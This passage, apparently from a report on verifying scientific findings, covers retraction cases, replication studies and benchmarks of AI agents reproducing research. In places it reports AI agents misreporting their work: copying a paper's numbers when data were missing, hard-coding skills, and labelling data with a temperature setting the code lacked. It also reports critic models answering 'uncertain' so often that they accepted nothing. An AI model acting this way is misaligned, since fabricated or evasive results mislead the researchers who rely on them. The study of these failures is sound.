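Another paper, published in May 2022, used the normalised data to predict survival and drug response. After *Nature* retracted the original, the researchers repeated their work with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results. They retracted their paper about three years after publication (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Checking their code alone could not have revealed the error, because it was already in the file they had downloaded. Ma and colleagues warn that researchers still use the early, error-prone data.

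An AI analyst could produce a dozen papers from one faulty table in a few days. Each might have a provenance record that is complete but goes back only to the downloaded file. A checker should find out how that file was made, whether the paper behind it has been corrected or retracted, and whether apparently independent studies all used it.

### One country's data in a global estimate

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used conventional regression, not AI, to link temperature and rainfall to economic growth in regions around the world. They projected that world income by mid-century would be 19% lower than without further climate change. For 2100, the projected loss under high emissions was about 62%, roughly three times similar earlier estimates. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, an anonymous reviewer found the results hard to believe but later approved the paper.

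Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the main error by repeating the analysis with one country left out each time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% for mid-century and from 62% to 23% for 2100, while leaving out any other country made only a slight difference.

To see how one country can do this, suppose 100 countries all grow by 3% a year, whatever the weather. Fifty have a warm year and 50 have an ordinary one, but a data error makes one of the countries with a warm year appear to shrink by 87%.

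| Country left out | Average growth, warm | Average growth, ordinary | Apparent effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20% | 3% | −1.80 points |
| A correct warm country | 1.16% | 3% | −1.84 points |
| An ordinary country | 1.20% | 3% | −1.80 points |
| The faulty country | 3% | 3% | 0 |

A country's influence is the estimate from all the data minus the estimate without that country. Uzbekistan's influence on the estimate for mid-century income was 19 − 6 = 13 percentage points. Calculating influence takes one extra run per country and doesn't require guessing in advance where the error is.

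A country may have a large influence on a result because its experience was unusual but real, so the critics looked at the figures themselves. Uzbekistan's economy appeared to lose almost 90% of its output in 2000, and some of its regions appeared to grow by more than 90% in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's annual growth over 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%. A simple search for impossible growth rates would also have caught the error.

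The authors' institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), traced the jump in 2000 to a currency conversion. Its *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the economy seemed to collapse where the two series met.

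Leaving out one country at a time can miss an error that several countries share, because the other affected countries still distort the result. To look for shared errors, the checker should leave out groups of countries, such as all those whose figures come from the same source.

The researchers corrected the figures for Uzbekistan, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, and changed how the model accounts for long-term economic trends. The estimated loss fell from 19% to 17%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the annual damage at 32 trillion dollars instead of 38 trillion and maintains that the core findings hold.

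Hsiang objected that scientists should not change the setup of an experiment to get the answer they want. PIK replied that each change answered a point raised by the critics. The estimates of 6% and 17% are hard to compare because both the data and the model differ. PIK reports that leaving out Uzbekistan now changes the estimate less, and that the result stays inside the main uncertainty range. But the researchers chose the new model after seeing how the old one failed.

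### The dispute over correlated regions

The original paper also understated its uncertainty. It used data from about 20 regions per country on average, which gave it far more data points than national figures would have. But the economies of regions in the same country tend to grow and shrink together. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the part of regional growth the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. At that correlation, the average of 20 regions is only about as informative as the average of 1.5 independent ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.65)), so the effective sample size is again small.

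Kotz and colleagues calculated their uncertainty with a method that groups data into clusters and allows for correlation within each cluster but not between clusters. They made each region its own cluster, so the method allowed for correlation between years in the same region but treated neighbouring regions as unrelated. Schötz found almost no correlation between years, so this choice accounted for the wrong kind of correlation.

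When Schötz allowed for correlation between regions, average annual temperature no longer had a significant effect on growth. The original paper had found that the high- and low-emission scenarios would be clearly distinguishable from 2049, but in the corrected analysis they did not become so before 2100.

The authors accepted the criticism in part. Their revision allows for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, because they found very little correlation beyond that distance. This widened the likely range of losses from 11–29% to 6–31%. It also lowered the probability that climate damage would cost more than building resilience by mid-century, from 99% to 91%, according to The Independent.

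Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores many strong correlations. These average correlations from the original model support the objection:

| Pair of regions | Less than 1,000 km apart | More than 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Different countries | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Within a country, the correlation does not fall with distance. The two sides may both be right about what they measured, because most distant pairs lie in different countries, so the average over all pairs does fall with distance. A limit of 500 kilometres will then miss much of the correlation within large countries such as Russia or China. The revised model might have weakened this correlation, but the authors could show whether it did by publishing the same table for that model.

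*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, almost 20 months after publication, because the changes were too large for a correction. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors take full responsibility and say they will submit a new version for peer review.

By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had based the damage estimates in its long-term climate scenarios on the result. The NGFS (2024) later added a notice about the criticism to its scenario page. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* shows a simple way to limit the harm from such errors. It used the same collection of regional data but replaced the figures for Uzbekistan with national ones because of the criticism.

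### A brain-scan classifier and a closed database

In 2017, Just and colleagues reported that machine learning could identify people with suicidal thoughts from their brain activity while they considered words such as "death". The classifier was 91% accurate. But as the review *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* notes, the study had only 17 participants with suicidal thoughts and 17 without. Even with a sound method, 31 correct answers out of 34 would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 76% to 98%.

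Other researchers doubted the result from the start, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023). Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording later reanalysed the data with the authors' code and concluded that the model was overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to chance features of these particular people. Overfitting commonly arises because researchers use all the participants to choose the most informative words and brain regions before testing the classifier on one participant at a time, so each person tested has already influenced the choice.

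While preparing their reply, Just and colleagues confirmed that their method was flawed. In the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), they say they plan to test the idea on new data. The journal retracted the paper on 6 April 2023 (Scimex), about five and a half years after publication. The researchers could have measured how well the classifier worked by repeating the choice of words and brain regions with each test person's data left out, or by testing the finished classifier on new people.

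Critics discredited the hydroxychloroquine paper much faster, even though they never saw its data. Mehra and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020. It covered 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals and used a database owned by the company Surgisphere, whose founder was a co-author. They reported that patients who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine.

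Outside researchers soon noticed figures that could not be right. For example, the paper listed more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere said it had assigned a hospital to the wrong continent. Three of the four authors then commissioned an independent audit, but the company refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. The three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, because they could no longer vouch for the data.

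Comparing the totals with official death counts before publication would have revealed a problem, but it could not have shown whether the records were genuine. To check that, an auditor would have needed the raw data, or at least confirmation from a sample of the hospitals that they had supplied the records.

### Errors that leave no trace

OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts within a day. Readers can find a mistake in a mathematical proof from the proof alone, but a paper about tumours or economic growth only summarises its evidence. To find errors in such papers, Gihawi and colleagues had to download and recount raw sequencing data, and Schötz needed the authors' code and data.

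Retractions show only the errors that somebody could find. In all four cases, the results also looked odd enough that someone searched for an error: a shrimp virus in human tumours, a loss three times larger than expected, 91% accuracy from 34 people, and too many deaths in Australia. If the faulty figures for Uzbekistan had moved the estimate from 6% to 8%, probably nobody would have checked them.

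The number of retractions does not show how many findings are wrong. *Nature* retracted 32 papers between 2020 and early December 2025, by Retraction Watch's count, but nobody knows how many of its other papers contain similar faults. A lack of criticism is weak evidence that an AI-generated finding is correct unless outsiders had access to the data and someone tried to disprove the finding.

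## Repeating published work: what people and AI agents achieve

To estimate how often published results hold up, researchers have to repeat the work in papers chosen regardless of whether anything in them looks odd. The largest effort of this kind is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers examined claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The study by Aczel and colleagues, in which analysts chose their own methods for the same data, was one part of SCORE. Two other parts measured how often people can reproduce and replicate published results.

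### Rerunning the original analysis

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. In the published version, only 144 papers had data shared by their authors. For another 38, the team obtained original sources, such as census records, from which it could try to rebuild the dataset. The team tested 143 of these 182 papers.

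A result counted as precisely reproduced if every number matched the reported one. It counted as approximately reproduced if the numbers were within 15% of the originals and any p-value was within 0.05 of the original. The second standard is lenient, since a p-value of 0.03 that comes out as 0.07 would pass even though the result is no longer significant.

| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
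|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Data only | 43% | 73% |
| Sources from which to rebuild the data | 11% | 38% |
| All 143 papers | 54% | 74% |

The "data only" row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones. The row covers only about 22 papers, so the true rate of precise reproduction could be anywhere from 26% to 63%.

The team confirmed the numbers of about 105 papers, or 17.5% of the original 600. Most of the others could not be tested. Code sharing may not fully explain the high rates in the top row, because careful researchers may be more willing to share. But analysts who have to write new code from a paper's description must guess at the steps it leaves out.

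An AI analyst writes code as it works, so all its findings could belong in the top row if the developer released the data and code. About one paper in eleven in that row still failed. Miske and colleagues list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as common causes.

### Testing the same claims on new data

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Some teams ran the experiment again with new participants, and others found existing data that the original researchers had not used. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. The choice of papers was less random than in the reproduction study because it depended on which replications were feasible and who was willing to do them.

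The usual criterion for replication is a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers met it. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect in a different pattern. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the effect explained about 1% of the variation instead of 6%.

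The success rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication also fails if its effect is much larger than the original. Anyone who quotes a replication rate should therefore say how the researchers defined success.

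A failed replication does not prove that an effect is absent. The replications typically had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but they could miss a smaller one. For example, a simple study needs about 330 people to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is only 0.10, the same study will detect it 44% of the time. Some effects were also expected to be smaller in the replications, because the team replicated only positive results, and chance had probably inflated some of them.

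Results were similar in laboratory biology, where researchers repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells and fewer than half of the results held up (The New York Times, 2026). These experiments are closer than psychology studies to tumour images and omics, but they tested specific laboratory effects. An AI analyst may search thousands of possible links and report the strongest, so its findings could hold up less often.

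### Predicting which claims will hold

Replication is slow and expensive, and DARPA hoped that AI could predict the result. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that three AI systems built for DARPA's SCORE program could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. Two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time.

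Later systems did better, but not consistently. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a competition that began in 2025. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them by the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

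| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of predictions | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | About half |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of SCORE claims, and the most confident predictions came true much less often than the teams' probabilities implied. About four in ten of the claims rated most likely to replicate did not. Such forecasts could help people decide which claims to test first, but they can't replace testing.

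### Agents with the data and the code

AI agents have become good at the easiest kind of repetition, which is running a study's original code on its original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In each task, the agent must produce a particular result, such as a coefficient or a value from a plot. The team removed the names of papers and authors from the files and blocked web search.

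Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, while Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right in 78% of the papers and Codex in 36%. Much of the gap came from routine software problems, such as missing packages or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code solved all of these, while Codex gave up on 18% of the tasks.

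These rates do not mean that 93% of social science is reproducible. Alizadeh and colleagues had first run the code themselves and, with ten exceptions, kept only results that came out identically three times. In the ten exceptions, data or code was missing, and the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Each agent attempted those ten tasks three times under each condition, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

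| What the agent received | Claude Code correct | Codex correct |
|---|---|---|
| The available data and code | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The same plus the published paper | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| The same plus the paper and an instruction to prefer results close to it | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that the data were missing. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the instruction to stay close to the published results. That fits Codex's results, but Claude Code did no worse with the paper and the instruction than with the paper alone. Either way, an agent that reproduces a finding should not see the reported result. A separate program can compare the agent's result with the reported one afterwards.

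Including a paper's title and authors can have a similar effect. On 28 papers from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% when the files included these details. Without them, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex 77%. The agents may have recognised some papers and recalled their results, though Codex's score fell partly because it could no longer get some of the code to run.

### Agents with the data but no code

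In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and a dataset, and had it write its own analysis. They ran the model five times on each of 180 SCORE studies. For 11 studies, it never produced a usable effect size. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24% of cases. Some of the datasets came from replications, which makes an exact match less likely.

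Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. The model's conclusion matched the original in 95% of them, and the analysts' conclusion matched in 83%. The analysts were free to choose their own methods, whereas the model was instructed to test the published claim and usually had the paper to follow, so its higher rate does not show that it was more accurate. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones and at only 0.11 with the analysts'.

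When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, or supplied only the abstract, the share of close matches barely changed (24% and 22%). The model apparently made little use of the methods description. But every version included the claim, which stated the original researchers' conclusion. A fairer test of a finding would give the agent a neutral question, such as whether two quantities are related, without the answer.

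### Agents with only the paper

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) turns 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science into 310 tasks, each with one results figure blacked out. An agent reads the rest of the paper, writes the code, runs the experiment and redraws the missing figure. It has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor. If the original experiment needed far more computing power, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

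The agent, Faraday, is a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex running on GPT-5.5. Each time a task came up in training, Faraday attempted it eight times. A judge scored the attempts, and training then made Faraday more likely to act as it had in the better ones.

There is no simple right answer to score against, because a good small experiment may produce a somewhat different figure. Falck and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a scoring guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. The judge, also Codex, then compared the new figure with the original, read the agent's code and could rerun it. It gave a score between 0 and 1 on each of five points and averaged them:

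- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well the results support the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes;
- how well the agent used its computing time;
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the tasks from AI-for-science papers, which it had not trained on. These figures compare Faraday with the other agents and don't measure what share of the papers it replicated.

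The scores also depend on the judge's accuracy. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at the tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most. Judging by the published rank correlations, the judge and an expert put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for two experts and 83% for two runs of the judge. The judge is therefore much more consistent than the experts, but on these difficult cases it agrees with them only slightly more often than chance. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

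The other agents' failures are more instructive than the scores. One paper tested whether an agent could explore a game, learn skills from it and use them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt to repeat this hard-coded the skills, so there was no learning to test. Codex tried to reproduce a figure comparing a model's accuracy at low and high temperatures. It labelled its data with the two temperatures, but the code that generated the data had no temperature setting. A checker who only compared the figures might have accepted both attempts. To find out whether an agent has repeated an experiment, someone has to confirm that its code contains the mechanism the original claim is about.

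Falck and colleagues warn against treating a failure as evidence against a paper. Faraday failed on several papers whose results they have good reason to trust, and they do not suggest that any of its failures indicates a fundamental problem with the original research. Papers omit many details, and an hour of limited computing may not be enough to recover them. SCORE's human analysts also did worst when they had to rebuild the most.

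### Agents that have to recognise a failed replication

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 claims that SCORE's human teams had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 met the team's criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not. The benchmark includes both kinds because an agent that declared every claim confirmed would get a perfect score if all the claims held up.

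The agent first extracts the claim and the method from the original paper and searches the web for suitable new data. Before it runs anything, it registers a plan that fixes the hypothesis, the data and the steps of the analysis, so a checker can see whether it changed its method after a disappointing result. It then carries out the analysis and decides whether the effect is significant and follows the original pattern. Another language model scores each stage by comparing the agent's plan and its interpretation of the results with the human team's documents, and by using the agent's logs and outputs to judge how it ran the analysis.

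| Model | Score for running the analysis | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 95 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 19 of 39 |

GPT-5-mini did no better than always answering "replicated", which would be correct for 20 of the 39 claims. With so few claims, GPT-5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the correct new data and, in the main test, existing analysis code, so that a failed search would not spoil the later stages. Even with this help, GPT-5's verdicts differed from the human ones on nine claims. Some errors arose when an agent translated code into Python and failed to detect that it had changed the calculation. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, its verdicts matched the human ones less often.

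Finding the data was much harder. GPT-5 found at least one of the right sources for 12 of the 19 studies whose new data were available online, and all of them for only three. These models are no longer current. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) says that a public leaderboard at Princeton has adopted the benchmark, so newer agents can take the same test.

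### Finding errors by reading

Having a model read a paper and point out its mistakes takes less work than repeating the study. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested this with SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the mistakes it reported, or about one in 16, matched known errors, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors.

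Models have improved greatly since o3, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. But reading a paper without its evidence still has limits. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model detected faults much more reliably when it also had the logs and code. No human or AI could have discovered from the text of the tumour-microbe paper that human DNA had inflated its counts.

### Critics that refuse to commit

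Another approach is to have AI agents check one another before a claim reaches a person. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tested this with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. The agents proposed, criticised and tried to refute claims, with the aim of lowering the false discovery rate (the share of accepted claims that are false).

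In many cases the researchers could not calculate that rate because Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that they accepted no claims. The models also missed many true claims. The table illustrates this with 100 hypothetical claims, half of them true.

| Reviewer | 50 true claims: accepted / rejected / uncertain | 50 false claims: accepted / rejected / uncertain | False discovery rate | True claims accepted |
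|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides | 40 / 10 / 0 | 10 / 40 / 0 | 10/50 = 20% | 80% |
| Rarely decides | 4 / 0 / 46 | 0 / 2 / 48 | 0/4 = 0% | 8% |
| Never decides | 0 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 50 | 0/0, undefined | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 50 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 50/100 = 50% | 100% |

The reviewer that rarely decides has a false discovery rate of zero, but it leaves people to check 94 of the 100 claims. The rate is also weak evidence of accuracy because it rests on only four accepted claims. A reviewer that was wrong about half the claims it accepted would still get all four right about 6% of the time. Developers who report a false discovery rate should also report how many claims got a verdict and how many of the true claims the system accepted.

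GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake of accepting nearly every claim, and its false discovery rate was 75%. A reviewer that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives, so GPT-5.4 probably added almost no information. Asking models to keep revising their own work raised the false discovery rate for every model tested.

"Uncertain" is sometimes the right answer. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, agents had to recognise that some results could not be reproduced because data were missing. A good test therefore includes some claims that the evidence cannot settle, and rewards abstention only on those.

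### What a successful reproduction shows

If an agent reruns an analysis and gets the reported number, a checker can conclude that the code and data produce that result and that the number was not invented or miscopied. As WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* points out, a match does not show that the measurements are valid or that the finding would hold in new data. A failure to match is also ambiguous, because it can come from poor documentation, different software or a mistake by whoever repeated the analysis.

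The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another, which suggests that reproducing a claim's numbers is little help in predicting how the claim will do on other tests. Suppose, using made-up but plausible rates, that half of all claims would replicate, and that the numbers can be reproduced for 95% of those claims and 85% of the others. A successful reproduction then raises the probability that a claim will replicate from 50% to just 53% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.85)), while a failed one lowers it to 25% (0.05/(0.05 + 0.15)). At these rates, reproduction is useful mainly for finding bad results.

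Agents can now reproduce results cheaply and in large numbers, but these successes do not show that a finding is real, because correctly rerunning a flawed analysis also reproduces its artefacts. If a thousand agents correctly reran the normalisation from the tumour-microbe study, each would find the same signal from a shrimp virus that was almost never present.

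## Testing the claim on new data and in experiments

Rerunning an analysis uses the same measurements, so only new evidence can show whether a claim holds beyond them. How much to trust a claim that passes a test on new evidence depends on the share of the AI analyst's claims that were true to begin with.

Suppose an AI analyst proposes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true. A team tests them all, using a test that detects 80% of true claims (80% power) and wrongly passes 5% of false ones (a 5% false-positive rate). On average, 40 true claims and 47.5 false ones pass, so fewer than half of the passing claims are true. The team then retests the passing claims on a second dataset.

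| Tests passed | True claims left | False claims left | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset only | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| First dataset and an independent second one | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| First dataset and a second one with the same artefact, which lets half of the false claims pass again | 32 | 23.8 | 57% |

Passing a test multiplies a claim's odds of being true by the pass rate of true claims divided by the pass rate of false ones. This factor is 0.8/0.05 = 16 for the independent dataset and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the dataset with the shared artefact.

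Testing on more datasets with the same fault can lower the share of surviving claims that are true. If the 23.8 remaining false claims pass because of the artefact, they will probably pass in a third dataset that has it too, while a fifth of the true claims will fail by chance. That leaves 25.6 true claims and 23.8 false ones, so the true share falls from 57% to 52%, although every surviving claim has passed three tests. A third dataset without the artefact would have raised the true share to 96%.

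True claims can also fail the test. They make up 15% of the claims that fail on the independent second dataset, or 33% if that dataset is smaller and gives only 44% power. First results tend to exaggerate effects, so the second dataset should be large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the reported one.

The starting share of true claims varies widely between tasks. Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of one model's designs for a target called RBX1 worked in the laboratory, compared with 3.7% for people in an earlier competition. If these rates were the starting shares for two sets of claims, a claim that passed the first test above would have a 91% chance of being true in the 40% set and a 38% chance in the 3.7% set.

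A team can estimate this share for its own AI analyst only if it records every claim it tested, including those that failed. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for a central registry of all AI-generated hypotheses, which would make such counts possible. They also found that 12 models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses, so a claim is not much more likely to be true just because several models suggest it.

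### Choosing the second dataset

The second dataset should come from different instruments, sites and processing. Different samples alone are not enough, because a hospital, laboratory or computer program can leave the same mark on new samples. For SAGE's claim that FABP5 and immune clusters together predict bladder-cancer survival, the options might look like this:

| Second dataset | What could still mislead |
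|---|---|
| New patients from the same hospitals | The hospitals' staining, scanners and mix of patients |
| Other hospitals that send samples to the same laboratory | The laboratory's handling of the RNA |
| Other hospitals and laboratories, but the same software and reference files | A processing fault, such as human DNA counted as bacterial |
| Other hospitals, laboratories and instruments, with raw data processed separately | A cause common to patients everywhere, such as smoking |

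Before opening the data, the checker should specify the genes, cut-offs and direction of the effect, and make sure that no patient appears in both datasets. Specifying the direction matters because a two-sided test at the 5% threshold gives a false positive in the predicted direction only 2.5% of the time.

If a new dataset differs from the original in both its patients and how they were measured, a failure to replicate the finding is hard to interpret. The original finding may have been an artefact, or the new patients may have a different form of the disease. A team with two new datasets could test the claim first on similar patients measured in a different way, then on different patients. A failure in the first test would point to the measurements, while a failure in only the second would suggest that the claim applies only to some patients.

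A checker can also use negative controls, which are associations that should not exist, to estimate how much two datasets share a fault. Suppose 40 negative controls pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate in the first dataset. If the second dataset is independent, about two of the 40 should pass again. If 20 do, the datasets probably share a fault, and their agreement on a claim is weak evidence for it.

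### When no experiment is possible

Climate scientists cannot rerun the twentieth-century climate with one factor changed, but they can test a claim about the past against instruments that work on different principles. Thermometers on weather balloons measure air temperature directly, while satellites infer it from the microwaves that oxygen emits. Errors caused by a drifting satellite orbit therefore don't affect the balloon measurements. Two reanalyses, which combine observations with a weather model to reconstruct past conditions, may be much less independent than they appear because both may have used the same satellite and balloon records.

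Another test is to predict something before anyone has observed it. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, climate scientists used a model to forecast a global cooling of about half a degree, which then occurred. An AI analyst that links a patch of warm sea to dry summers could publish a forecast each spring. If the link were worthless and dry summers were as common as wet ones, the analyst would get at least nine of ten forecasts right only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Ten forecasts take ten years, but newly transcribed ship logbooks or newly drilled ice cores can test the link sooner, provided the analyst has not already seen that data, in training or since.

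Physical laws can rule out some claims. Water vapour releases about 2.5 million joules per kilogram when it condenses into rain. One extra millimetre of rain per day over the whole Earth would therefore release about 29 watts per square metre, which the atmosphere would have to lose. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a heating effect of only about 4 watts per square metre, so a claimed global increase in rain of that size is almost certainly a data error. The same increase is possible in a single region, but the extra water must have come from somewhere, and a checker can look for its source in records of wind, humidity and evaporation. Passing this check is only weak evidence for a claim, since many false claims are physically possible.

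### Leukaemia drugs and liver targets from Google's AI co-scientist

In biology, an experiment can test a supposed cause more directly than a second dataset can, because researchers can change the cause themselves. If they switch off a gene in randomly chosen cell cultures, the hospital and the mix of patients can no longer explain a difference between those cultures and the rest.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system whose agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for concentrations at which to test them. The scientists then reviewed the system's suggestions and chose which drugs to test.

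Some candidates, including binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence, while others, including KIRA6 and leflunomide, were new ideas for this disease. The researchers tested the selected drugs on leukaemia cells in the laboratory and report that candidates inhibited several cell lines at concentrations that could be used in patients. However, many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail as treatments.

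The system proposed three epigenetic targets for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Epigenetic targets are parts of the machinery that controls which genes are active. Researchers then used organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells, to test drugs aimed at these targets. Gottweis and colleagues report less scarring and some regeneration of liver cells. An organoid is closer to a real liver than a single layer of cells, but organoid tests can't show whether a drug is safe or effective in a person.

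The abstract and introduction highlight the candidates that worked but don't give the number that failed. Readers need both numbers, because four successes among five drugs would be impressive, but 40 useless drugs would produce about two apparent successes by chance at a 5% false-positive rate. Even a high success rate would partly reflect the scientists' judgment, since they discarded the system's suggestions they found unconvincing. To measure what the system adds, researchers would have to test its candidates alongside drugs that experts chose without it, preferably without the testers knowing which were which.

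A third test compared the system's answer with the result of a finished but unpublished experiment. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which help spread genes between bacteria, came to be in many bacterial species. The system proposed that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts, which was what the researchers had found. This kind of test is useful because the answer is already known but not yet public, though a checker should still read the prompt and the team's earlier papers for hints of the answer.

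### A CRISPR-like system found by Claude agents

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic calls array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART), involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of a gene-editing technology.

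*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

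The announcement combined several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The repeats exist | Strong: they are visible in the DNA sequence, and anyone with the sequence can count them |
| The virus uses them to make RNA | Good: laboratory tests found distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of a virus's RNA in published infection data |
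| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | Not shown |
| The system does something similar to CRISPR | Unknown: the resemblance is in the layout |
| Nobody had found the pattern before | Disputed |

On the system's function, the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says only that the RNA data suggest an enzyme system directed by a set of different RNAs. To test this, biologists could purify the enzyme and see whether it copies those RNAs into DNA. They could also remove the repeats from the virus and see whether it still infects bacteria normally. As of early October, the system's function was still unknown.

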